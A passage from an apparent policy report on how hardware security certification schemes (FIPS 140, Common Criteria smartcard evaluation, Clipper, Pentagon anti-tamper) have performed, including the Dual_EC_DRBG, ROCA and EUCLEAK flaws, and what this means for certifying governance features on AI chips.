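Other reports give longer times. Corsec quotes an average of 728 days for FIPS 140-3 modules in May 2024, when the programme had barely begun to issue certificates under the new standard. In July 2025, Menting still put the wait before review at almost two years. The average completion rate does not show these differences, and it includes certificates issued after a shortened review.

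The latest figures are much better. On November 30, 2026, NIST listed 181 modules in process, 104 fewer than FedRAMP had counted in July, a drop of about 23 a month. Unless many vendors withdrew, the programme must have completed at least 23 modules a month on average, in addition to matching the number of new arrivals. At that pace, a new module should wait no more than about eight months.

The list also shows who must act next. NIST names 172 of the 181 modules. Government reviewers were examining 69, had received laboratories' answers to comments on another 19, and had not started on 13. Another 65 were with laboratories, which had to correct a submission or answer the reviewers' comments. More reviewers would do little to speed up those 65. Celi and colleagues likewise attribute past delays of up to two years to incomplete submissions and unclear documents as well as limited staff.

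NIST listed 226 modules under test at the laboratories on November 28, only slightly fewer than a year earlier. If many of them finish testing at once, the government's queue could quickly grow again.

### Shorter reviews and automation

The programme has tried to save its reviewers' time in three ways. One was to offer interim validations, in 2024, to vendors that had submitted modules before that year. According to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, these certificates lasted two years instead of five and carried reduced assurance because the reviews were less rigorous. atsec thought the queue had much improved by late 2024, but Lawlor says the measure did not significantly shorten waiting times. Interim certificates began to expire in June 2026, so some of those modules may also have needed a second review.

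In October 2025, the programme told laboratories that it would carry out narrower, "focused" reviews of some modules, such as level 1 software. It aimed for a six-month queue by the end of the year and no queue by mid-2026. The US government was shut down at the time. The reviewers were classed as essential and kept working, but the staff who processed NIST's fees did not, and a submission can't move forward until NIST receives its fee.

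The programme missed its target, since FedRAMP counted more modules in July 2026 than Lawlor had in September 2025, but it had come close by the end of November. Of the 13 modules then waiting for a review to start, nine had entered that stage in about the previous five weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix, had been there since 2025. SafeLogic's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* says the company submitted its module on May 19, and that module had been through its first review by the end of November.

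Automation may save more time in the long run. In the system that Celi and colleagues describe, the laboratory submits its evidence in a standard, machine-readable form. A server works out which requirements apply to the module and immediately reports anything missing, so reviewers receive fewer incomplete files. NIST began bringing the system into regular use in 2026. A person must still check that a submission makes sense, for example that a vendor hasn't described a network switch as software.

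The project does not cover physical tests, so automation would speed up the paperwork for an AI chip but not the work of testing whether someone could open the chip and read its key. Shortened reviews also give reviewers less chance to notice a laboratory's careless work.

### When the old certificates lapsed

FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, and NIST announced years in advance that all remaining certificates under the older standard would lapse on September 21, 2026. Modules with lapsed certificates kept working, but NIST moved them to a "historical" list. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* says agencies should not include historical modules in new purchases.

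Many cloud companies had a replacement module that was still waiting for its certificate. FedRAMP let them switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on their historical module, or move to the replacement before it was certified. Companies that chose either of the last two options had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP refused to recommend any of the three and described the backlog as NIST's problem.

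In NIST's strict view, a module without a certificate gives no protection, but the government had to let cloud companies use such modules because it had not reviewed them in time. A regulator of AI chips could face the same pressure. If its reviewers fell a year behind, it would have to delay sales of new chips or let manufacturers ship them on the promise of a later certificate.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

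The weaknesses described so far are in testing and review. The Dual_EC_DRBG episode is a harder problem because the suspected flaw was in the standard itself.

Cryptographic modules make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can find the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved random number generators. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, and supplied its two constants, *P* and *Q*, both points on an elliptic curve.

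The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of the resulting point. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the *x*-coordinate of that point as its next secret number. Someone who sees the output normally can't work backwards to *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

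*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Multiplying the output point by *d* therefore gives the attacker the next secret number, and with it all of the generator's later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Cryptographers had criticised the generator in 2006 because its output was slightly biased. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible back door. They said nobody could rule out that the NSA knew *d*, but did not claim that it did. NIST left the generator in the standard, and laboratories kept testing products that contained it. RSA Security, a large supplier of cryptographic software, made the generator the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do this under a contract.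 RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

The standard allowed users to generate their own constants, which would have removed the danger. But Steve Marquess of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptographic library, wrote in 2013 that a module had to use the published constants to be validated, so the validation programme discouraged the safer choice. Marquess also disclosed that OpenSSL's validated version of the generator had passed the required tests despite a bug that made it unusable in practice, and that nobody had noticed the bug.

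In September 2013 the *New York Times* and other news organisations used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *Times* linked these efforts to Dual_EC_DRBG. No published document contains *d*, and the NSA has never confirmed having it. Michael Wertheimer, then the agency's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the NSA should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers showed that a back door was possible.

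The laboratories could not catch this, because a product that followed the standard exactly was as vulnerable as the standard. The NSA was well placed to recognise the danger, but part of its job is to read foreign communications, and a secret way into widely used products would help it do so. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether its advice was excellent or deliberately harmful. Foreign buyers of a US-evaluated AI chip would have the same worry.

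Even a government that trusts the NSA has reason to avoid back doors, because someone else may take them over. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a *Q* different from the standard's. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another. If they knew the matching *d*, they could decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

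Within days of the 2013 reports, NIST advised against using the generator. It reopened the standard for public comment and removed the generator from the revised version in 2015. An outside panel reviewed NIST's work in 2014 and told it to hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST also wrote down rules for developing standards more openly, and it chose its main post-quantum algorithms through a public international competition in which outside cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates. It still consults the NSA, as US law requires.

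## High-level Common Criteria certification of secure chips, and the flaws it missed

FIPS 140 testers mostly check that a module has the defences on a list. Europe's smartcard laboratories spend weeks or months attacking a chip with lasers, fine probes and electron microscopes. In France and Germany, government agencies with some 20 years' experience then review the results. Although the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, this is the strongest evidence from any commercial scheme that private evaluators can certify hardware that attackers may physically possess.

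Smartcards need such treatment because the person carrying one may profit from breaking it. The chip inside is a secure element, a small microcontroller that creates and stores keys and signs messages. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) explains that a secure element has to protect its secrets even after an adversary gets hold of it, and that designers keep it simple to leave less to attack. An AI chip's device key would need the same protection. A manufacturer could store the key in a separate secure element or in a similar block of the processor itself.

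### The highest level of vulnerability analysis

Each of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels bundles many requirements, and a vendor can meet a stricter version of one requirement without moving up a level. Vulnerability analysis is the most important requirement for secure chips and has its own scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) equates AVA_VAN.4 with resistance to moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 with resistance to high attack potential.

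According to *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), a paper from the industry's trade body, Eurosmart, European rules require at least level 4 with AVA_VAN.5 for the chips in identity documents. On its own, level 4 now requires resistance only to "enhanced-basic" attack potential, two steps below high. With AVA_VAN.5 added, evaluators must test the chip against high attack potential, the most the scheme demands, so the AVA_VAN number is a better guide to a secure chip's resistance than the overall level.

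The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the rules for this work in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The rules include a catalogue of attacks that evaluators must consider, compiled by chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies. It covers physical changes to the circuit, faults induced by light or voltage, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a chip's timing, power use or radiation. Only outlines of the attacks are public, and certification bodies hold the details. Laboratories are also meant to look for attacks outside the catalogue.

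Evaluators get help that an outside attacker lacks. They can read design documents and source code. They may also receive "open samples", on which they can switch off some protections, or samples whose secret keys they already know. These samples let an evaluator find a weak spot quickly and then check whether the normal product's defences cover it.

### Scoring an attack

When evaluators find a possible attack, they use an official table to score how difficult it is to develop ("identification") and how difficult it is to repeat on another chip by following the attack developer's instructions ("exploitation"). They then add the two scores.

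Suppose a foreign laboratory wants to extract the device key from the security block of an AI chip. It needs two or three months, experts in two fields, documents that the manufacturer shares only under a nondisclosure agreement, 20 chips and a high-end electron microscope. After that, one expert with the same microscope can extract the key from another chip in a few days.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
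|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in different fields | 7 | One expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents | 2 | Nothing more | 0 |
| Sample chips | Under 30 | 1 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke, over €200,000 | 5 | Bespoke | 6 |
| Special samples | None | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 20 | | 14 |

The attack scores 34. A chip counts as resistant to high attack potential if every attack the evaluators find scores at least 31, so this chip would pass if they found no easier attack. Scores of 25 to 30 correspond to moderate resistance, 21 to 24 to "enhanced-basic", and 16 to 20 to basic.

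Small changes in judgement can reverse the verdict. If one expert could develop the attack alone, the score would fall by two points. If a cheaper microscope were also enough to repeat it, the score would fall by another two, to 30, and the chip would fail. The vendor can challenge the evaluators' figures before certification, and if they can't agree, the certification body decides.

An attack scores much lower when many chips share the key it extracts. If the laboratory in the example had extracted a master key common to every chip, nobody would need to repeat the attack, so the 14 points for exploitation would disappear. The remaining 20 points would give the chip only basic resistance. Each AI chip therefore needs its own device key, as most location-check proposals already assume.

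### High attack potential and a state with years to work

Many states could carry out the hypothetical attack. A well-funded criminal group might even be able to, since RAND's third category of attacker, OC3, covers ten experienced professionals working for several months with $1 million. "Resistant to high attack potential" means that competent evaluators found no attack below a certain difficulty. It does not mean that no attack exists, or that the attacks they did find would be too expensive for an intelligence service.

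The table's clearest limitation is how it scores time. Its longest band is "over four months", and evaluators may use it only if their measurements support an estimate that long. An attack that takes six months therefore gets the same points for time as one that takes two years. An attack can also count as "not practical", which by itself earns the high rating. ENISA suggests a general limit for this of three to five years, the period after which issuers normally replace a generation of cards. A state that expects to use its AI chips for five years could reasonably start a three-year project to unlock them.

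Evaluators have much less time than an OC4 attacker can spend. Under ENISA's guidance, testing a new chip takes about three person-months, after the initial analysis of possible weaknesses. An OC4 operation can involve 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. Having the source code and special samples saves evaluators a lot of effort, but a 400-fold difference in labor leaves room for attacks they had no time to try.

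An attack also scores up to nine points in the table if developing it requires the most closely guarded design information, so a manufacturer gets credit for keeping secrets that a state may be able to steal. This credit is reasonable when the attacker is a criminal who would have to bribe an engineer, but an intelligence service may already have an agent in the company or a copy of its files.

The rule on sample chips also suits cards better than AI processors. If a maker produces millions of a chip, an attack that needs 2,000 samples to develop counts as not practical. But a smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 chips. Few governments would destroy 2,000 expensive processors for research, but one that wanted to unlock several hundred thousand might.

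The separate score for exploitation is more useful to an export-control official, because it indicates how easily an attack can be repeated on more chips. If extracting each key took a week on one microscope, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would take about 192 years. A state could buy 100 microscopes and finish in about two years, though it would also need people to operate them. The official would do better to ask for both scores than for the rating "high", which doesn't show how they differ.

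### The laboratories and their licences

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) describes what an evaluation laboratory, which the scheme calls an ITSEF, must be able to do. Its evaluators must understand semiconductor physics, read circuit diagrams down to individual transistors, and know enough mathematics to carry out side-channel attacks. They must also be able to invent new attacks and adapt known ones to the chip they are evaluating.

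A laboratory must own most of its tools and have unlimited access to the rest. The tools include lasers, probe stations and focused ion beams, which can cut or add connections inside a chip. Evaluators may rely on trained operators for the most expensive machines, but they must know enough to direct the operators. An operator who normally looks for manufacturing defects won't necessarily know what an attacker would do with the same machine.

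The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has replaced SOG-IS, the agreement under which European countries recognised one another's certificates. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, the new scheme went live on February 27, 2025, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the first two certificates six weeks later. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the old national schemes could not issue new certificates from the start of March 2026.

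EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". ENISA's *First EUCC Certificate at level substantial* (2025) explains that a laboratory or certification body needs accreditation from its national accreditation body for either level. For the high level, the country's cybersecurity certification authority must also authorise it. The authorisation matters because general accreditation might not show whether a laboratory can break a modern chip.

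The agencies' role varies by country, as the interviews in ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) show. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has one of the largest certification bodies in the EU and issues certificates itself, while a separate unit of about 20 people supervises the scheme. Sweden's authority has decided to only supervise and leave EUCC certification to companies. The Netherlands relies on private certification bodies even at the high level. One of these is TrustCB, whose *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists an AVA_VAN.5 certificate for a secure element from the chip maker NXP, which the private laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated.

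For such a chip, private companies both do the testing and issue the certificate, under public supervision. The argument that an expert agency reviews the laboratory's work is therefore stronger in Germany or France than in the Netherlands, although the certificates are valid throughout the EU. An official at BSI told ENISA that countries interpret the rules for delegating certification to private bodies slightly differently, which will make it harder for them to review one another.

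### Duration, price and later changes

The three person-months cover only the attacks on a new chip. Evaluators must also review documents, inspect the sites where the chip is designed and made, and answer the certification body's questions. Software that runs on an already certified chip needs one to three person-months of testing, because the evaluators can build on the earlier work. No official figure exists for the whole process, but Roche calls evaluations at the top level "extremely time consuming" and says the delays leave manufacturers selling technology that might look outdated.

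Vendors negotiate prices privately with laboratories. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day, three person-months of testing, or about 60 working days, would cost €90,000. Document review, site inspections, equipment and the vendor's own staff would add to this. Spain's national body charges nothing for a certificate at the high level, whereas a Dutch private body charges a fee. The testing company Applus+ obtained authorisation in two countries partly to give its customers this choice.

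Chips and attacks also change after certification. In 2020, Eurosmart pointed out that certificates under the old agreement showed only that a product had met the requirements on the day of certification. EUCC requires vendors to handle vulnerabilities after that date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) adds rules for reassessing an unchanged product when new threats appear. If the product fails reassessment, the certification body must withdraw the certificate and may issue a narrower one.

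Under the same regulation, fixing an exploitable vulnerability normally counts as a major change and requires a new evaluation. The evaluation is needed to check that the repair works, but it means a manufacturer with an urgent fix must either wait or ship an uncertified version.

The regulation also recommends a protection profile for secure subsystems within larger chips. An AI chip manufacturer could therefore seek certification for only the block that holds the device key. That certificate would have the same gap as a FIPS 140 validation of the key store alone.

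### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

Researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced weak RSA keys, a flaw now called ROCA (Nemec, Sys, Svenda et al., 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*). RSA is a widely used public-key method whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two secret prime numbers behind a public key.

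Infineon's software constructed primes in a special form to save time, which left far fewer possible primes than if it had chosen them freely. Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 140 processor-years. Without the flaw, it would have taken more than six million billion processor-years. A thousand rented processors could break a flawed key in about seven weeks.

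The researchers compared keys from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard, and noticed that Infineon's looked different. They needed neither a microscope nor Infineon's confidential documents. They reported the flaw to the company in February 2017, and the public learned of it in October. An attacker would need only the public key, so the chip's tamper protection would not stop the attack.

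Svenda estimates that the flaw affected one to two billion chips. These chips were in identity cards from Austria, Estonia, Slovakia and Spain, and in 25 to 30% of the world's Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which protect keys in computers. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards. According to Nemec and colleagues, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in products validated under FIPS 140-2 or certified under Common Criteria at level 5 with extra requirements.

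Infineon said it had adopted the method after thorough reviews, that BSI had certified the software, and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. This is probably true, and it shows where the laboratories were weak. They specialised in making chips leak secrets or malfunction, but this flaw was in the mathematics of a chip that was working as designed. Their tests of the random number generator would not have revealed it either, because the problem arose later, when the software turned random numbers into primes.

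Secrecy made independent review less likely, because Infineon had not published its method and outside mathematicians could not examine it until they inferred it from the keys. A government or company that wants to keep a chip's cryptography secret should have good reason to believe that its own reviewers are better than everyone else.

### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

Seven years later, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, announced another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software, called EUCLEAK. It affected signatures made with elliptic curves, a newer public-key method. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with secret values. Roche could recover the signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation.

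Roche worked on the project for about two years, with an interruption. The measuring equipment and computer cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000, but thinks the attack would have worked without it. Once developed, the attack took a few minutes with the target device and about a day of computation. Better software could cut the computation to less than an hour. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, and found the same weakness in newer Infineon chips, including a TPM.

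Roche counts about 80 evaluations of the chips and the vulnerable software between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the others. BSI issued all but two of the certificates on Roche's list. The list includes passport-grade chips, but Roche did not test the attack on passports. heise online later reported in *EUCLEAK* that some products certified by BSI apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates for updated software.

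The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were not independent. If they had been, and each had had a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 missed it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Roche's list groups the certificates into 35 series, so more than half were renewals or updates of earlier ones. Evaluators of a revised chip reuse earlier results, as they are meant to under the rules, so they may repeat an earlier mistake.

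BSI and the laboratories have not publicly explained in detail why they missed the flaw. Part of the reason may be that evaluators concentrated on the step of the calculation that attackers usually target. Roche tried that step first and found nothing. The flaw was in a later step. Roche knows of no earlier side-channel attack on the algorithm Infineon used there, so an evaluator working from known attacks could have judged that algorithm safe.

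Still, two years of outside work is a poor measure of how hard the flaw was for evaluators to find, because Roche spent much of that time reconstructing software that they could have read. Variable timing in code that handles a secret is a standard warning sign, and Roche was surprised to find it in such a sensitive operation. The laboratories probably had enough time to find the flaw, at least over 14 years, but may never have had a reason to look at that step again.

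The miss looks worse under the scheme's scoring table, which gives two years of expert work only 11 points for time and expertise. With publicly available information, few samples and specialised but affordable equipment, the attack would score roughly 23 to 28 in total, depending on how one rates the test card and the skill needed to repeat the attack. That is below the 31 points required for AVA_VAN.5, so by the scheme's own standard the chips should not have had that rating. The person who demonstrated the attack had a budget far smaller than a state's.

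Roche told Infineon, the affected vendors and the French and German agencies in April 2024. Infineon had a working patch 14 weeks later, and Roche published in September. The disclosure went smoothly, but it depended on the finder wanting the flaw fixed. An intelligence service that had found it in 2012 could have secretly used it for 12 years.

### Payment terminals and the gaps between parts

ROCA and EUCLEAK were flaws in a chip's software. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson of Cambridge University, describes a different kind of flaw in two widely used payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Someone with basic technical skills and cheap tools could record customers' card details and PINs, despite defences in both terminals that were meant to detect tampering.

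Most of those defences worked as intended. The designers had protected the terminals' own secrets but not the connection that carried data to and from the customer's card. Evaluators who checked each defence separately could have passed all of them and still missed the unprotected connection.

The British government's certification body had not certified either terminal, though Visa had approved both and the British banks' trade association described them as evaluated under the Common Criteria. The evaluation reports were secret. The study is therefore weak evidence against AVA_VAN.5 evaluation under an expert agency. It is better evidence that buyers who have no way to check can mistake "evaluated" for "certified".

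An AI chip could have a similar gap between its secure element and the firmware that sends it location replies to sign. A regulator who wants assurance about the location check needs evaluators to attack the whole path from the server's challenge to the signed reply.

### Certificates and later flaws in the statistics

Individual cases can't show how often certification fails. The sec-certs project has tried to measure this by collecting public Common Criteria documents and matching certified products with entries in the US national vulnerability database. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024) found in *sec-certs* that products certified against stricter versions of some requirements tended to have fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities.

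This suggests that the extra work does some good, but there are other explanations. Smartcard chips usually have the strictest certificates, but they are also much simpler than operating systems or network equipment, so they should have fewer flaws. Some of their flaws may also remain undiscovered because manufacturers restrict access to samples and documents, and few outsiders own the equipment to test the chips. The chips with the EUCLEAK flaw, for example, would have counted as a success before 2024. The study also compared certified products only with each other, so it could not show how they compare with uncertified ones.

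The project's *Chain of Trust* (2024) found that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on a dozen or so certified components. Reusing certified components saves a great deal of repeated evaluation, but a flaw in one component can affect hundreds of products whose evaluators had been told to trust that component. If several AI chip manufacturers bought the same certified security block, a state would need to develop only one attack to threaten all of them.

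### The case for the laboratories

Defenders of the scheme can fairly say that these failures were rare and that the products are still far harder to attack than ordinary chips. In 2020, the security team of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken reported extracting the secrets from Trezor hardware wallets, which used a general-purpose microcontroller instead of a secure element. The attack took about 15 minutes with the wallet and several hundred dollars' worth of equipment, and the team estimated that a ready-made tool could sell for about $75. EUCLEAK also requires only minutes with the device, but an expert took two years to find it.

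These two examples are not a fair sample, and chip makers might well have built strong defences for banks and passport offices without any evaluation. But certification gives them a reason to keep improving those defences, because the evaluators' list of attacks grows and a chip that passed ten years ago may fail today. Roche has more reason than most to doubt the certificates, but he still advises people to use an affected YubiKey rather than no security key, since it protects them well against the much more common danger of fake login pages.

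Counting only ROCA, EUCLEAK and similar cases also leaves out the flaws that evaluators caught. When a laboratory breaks a chip before certification, the manufacturer repairs it and the public never hears about the flaw. GAO's audit of the American scheme found that evaluators discovered software flaws in nearly every product, even at much lower assurance levels, so European laboratories with better equipment very likely find some too.

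But nobody outside the scheme can tell how large this hidden benefit is. It may be large, and probably is for the well-known attacks that laboratories try on every chip. The best evidence would be a count of the attacks scoring below 31 points that evaluators found and manufacturers then fixed, grouped by type to protect trade secrets. European agencies could publish this count each year. They could also have a second laboratory test some chips that had already passed, without showing it the first laboratory's results, and report how often it found something new.

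## Government evaluation when the device's holder is the opponent

Smartcard laboratories test chips against attackers who have bought or stolen a card. A few government programmes make the harder assumption that the device will spend months or years with a foreign state, or with a user who wants to disable part of it. These programmes are closer to the AI chip problem than Type 1 certification is, because Type 1 relies on loyal users and strict custody. The Clipper chip had to preserve government access against its owner's wishes. The Pentagon's anti-tamper programme protects weapons that an enemy may capture, and nuclear inspectors leave seals in plants run by the states they are inspecting.

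### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the US government announced an encryption chip for telephones and similar equipment, which became known as Clipper. It was meant to protect sensitive but unclassified conversations from everyone except officials with legal authority to listen. Users had good reason to want the encryption but no reason to want officials to have access, so the chip had to stop them from disabling the access while keeping the encryption. This makes Clipper the closest precedent for a governance feature in an AI chip.

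Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review*, describe how the access worked. Each conversation had its own session key, *K*. The chip encrypted *K* with a key unique to the device, *U*, added the device's identification number, and encrypted the result with a "family key", *F*. At the start of the conversation it sent the resulting package, the law enforcement access field:

*F*(ID, *U*(*K*))

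Here *F*( ) and *U*( ) stand for encryption with those keys. Officials who intercepted a call used a decoder to remove the outer layer and read the identification number. Two escrow agents each held one part of *U*. The officials needed both parts to reconstruct *U*, which let them recover *K* and decrypt the call.

The NSA both designed and evaluated Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher. The government kept Skipjack secret mainly to protect its own access to users' encrypted communications. Anyone who learned the cipher could have built devices that worked with genuine Clipper equipment but left out a valid access field, which the government needed to decrypt messages. The chip's tamper resistance therefore protected the government's access as well as the user's keys. A laboratory that read the cipher out of one chip could have helped everyone else evade that access without opening another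 chip.

### Five outsiders and a secret cipher

Because the public could not examine Skipjack, the president directed that respected outside experts see the details and publish their findings. NIST invited eleven people, who would need security clearances, and five accepted. They came from Sandia National Laboratories, Georgetown University and three companies. One of them, David Maher of AT&T, was working on his employer's telephone security device, which used the chip.

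They first met on June 21 and published an interim report on July 28. In those five weeks they could not repeat the NSA's evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year. So they mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and evaluated Skipjack, and ran some tests of their own. Dorothy Denning ran statistical tests at the NSA, with programming help from its staff, to see whether the encrypted output revealed anything about the key or the message. The reviewers also looked for known kinds of mathematical weakness and, with help from Skipjack's designer, compared it with the ciphers in Type 1 equipment.

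They found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. Trying every key also looked impractical. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than DES, the civilian standard at the time, so there were 2²⁴ times as many possible keys. If the price of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

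This comparison depended on the strength of DES, which the reviewers chose because nobody had shown that they could break it. Five years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. A machine that could do the same to Skipjack would still have cost about $4 trillion at 1998 prices, so the verdict was sound for the time being. The government declassified Skipjack that year, and the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. The attack did not work against the full cipher.

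The reviewers were right about Skipjack, but the president had asked for experts to assess only the algorithm. The reviewers knew this was too narrow. Brickell and colleagues write that security also depended on, among other things, the access field, the escrow agents' protection of the keys, and the chip's resistance to reverse engineering. One reviewer, Walter Tuchman, had begun to investigate the chip's resistance. But parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so the group left everything except the cipher for a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the access mechanism, which the cipher review had not covered.

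For AI chips, the equivalent mistake would be to treat excellent cryptographers' approval of the signature algorithm in a location check as approval of the whole check. The algorithm is probably already the strongest part, and evaluators would still have to attack everything else between the challenge and the reply.

The review is more encouraging as a way of opening a secret evaluation to outsiders. Five people with full access could confirm in weeks that the NSA had made a serious effort, which took much less work than repeating the evaluation. However, they relied on the agency's account of that effort and ran their tests on a computer it provided. Skipjack's classification also barred foreign nationals, so a similar panel would do little to reassure a foreign buyer of AI chips. According to an August 1993 EFF newsletter, the administration had decided not to seek legislation limiting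 other encryption, so Clipper's opponents had alternatives. A buyer who distrusts a compulsory governance feature may find no comparable chip without it.

### Weapons that an enemy may take apart

*The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, by Huber and Scott, lists foreign sales, accidental loss and capture as the ways military technology can be compromised. In 1999 the Pentagon told the services to build anti-tamper protection into weapons with critical technology. Typical measures are software that stays encrypted until the system needs it, and coatings that make a chip hard to remove or dissect without ruining it.

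GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), an audit of the programme, reports that such measures are meant to delay or discourage reverse engineering and will not prevent it. Delay is enough if the secret loses its value in the meantime. A radar technique that an enemy needs eight years to copy may be obsolete by then.

A regulator could judge an AI chip in the same way, by asking how many years a state would need to defeat its protection and how long the chip will be worth restricting. If a state would need three years and the chip will be worth restricting for five, the protection is useful for three of those five years. However, an enemy who learns a design secret from one captured missile usually has what they wanted, whereas the holder of 10,000 AI chips may have to repeat an attack on each one. Evaluators of weapons therefore have less reason than evaluators of AI chips to measure the resources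 needed to repeat an attack.

### Who sets the level and who checks it

Under the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last changed in 2020, the services and defense agencies set requirements for their own systems based on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. The department's *DoD Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) adds two considerations: foreign adversaries' interest and skill, and the system's known vulnerabilities. A fighter aircraft for export could thus need more protection than a similar one that is not exported. The Air Force, as executive agent for the whole department, writes the technical guidance and compares plans across programmes.

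The services and agencies must also arrange evaluations that are independent of the programme developing the weapon. The NSA confirms that the cryptography is as strong as the rest of the protection requires, and the Air Force confirms that the system meets its requirements before export. The programme manager still has some influence, since he or she writes the verification plan and pays for the verification, according to AcqNotes' *Testing for Anti-Tamper*. But the manager cannot shop around for a lenient certificate, because the executive agent or a representative of the service or agency must approve the plan.

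Evaluation begins early. A pamphlet from the U.S. Air Force (2013) set four evaluation points, starting with a technical concept and a cost estimate before the design existed. The 2022 guidebook has these deadlines:

| Document | Weapon for US forces | Weapon for export |
|---|---|---|
| Concept plan | 105 days before technology development begins | 105 days before the US quotes a price or signs an offer |
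| Initial plan | 60 days before full development begins | 60 days after the contract award |
| Final plan | 60 days before the critical design review | The same |
| Evaluation plan | 60 days after that review | The same |
| Evaluation report | 60 days before the decision to start production | 60 days before export |

The last deadline is the most useful for AI chips, because it ties the evaluation to a decision the government controls. A chip maker that had to deliver such a report 60 days before its first export would have a strong reason to involve evaluators before it finished the chip.

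An ordinary AI chip would not qualify for the programme under its current rules. The guidebook excludes unmodified commercial technology because the programme exists to protect capabilities that give US forces an advantage. The evaluators' methods could still work for AI chips, but officials would need a new legal basis for applying them to a commercial product.

### What the auditors found

GAO examined 17 weapon programmes in 2003 and studied six closely. In one, anti-tamper protection raised the total unit cost by an estimated $31 million, or 10%. Another needed a budget increase of $56 million, also 10%, and was waiting for separate funds before attempting any protection. A third agreed to pay $12.5 million after rejecting some techniques in its contractor's $35 million proposal, and officials said the work had contributed to a six-month delay.

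One office expected to spend $87 million on protecting two technologies, half of it on tests, and thought the work might take five years. Testing would therefore cost about $22 million per technology, more than 200 times the rough estimate of €90,000 for attack testing on a new smartcard chip. The comparison is loose, because the budget was a forecast for several techniques on a military system, but it suggests that testing can cost far more outside a small, familiar class of chip.

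Protections added late caused the worst technical problems. One team applied a protective coating without consulting the engineers responsible for the rest of the system, and found out just before production that it caused malfunctions. In another programme, a generic coating also made the system malfunction. A national laboratory's attempted fix melted key components, and the contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. An enclosure or coating could cause similar problems on an AI processor, which has to shed a lot of heat.

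Officials also disagreed about what needed protecting. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager thought a system needed no protection because none of its critical technology was classified, although the programme office estimated that 30 units had already been lost in military operations. In another case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned about both versions from the unprotected one.

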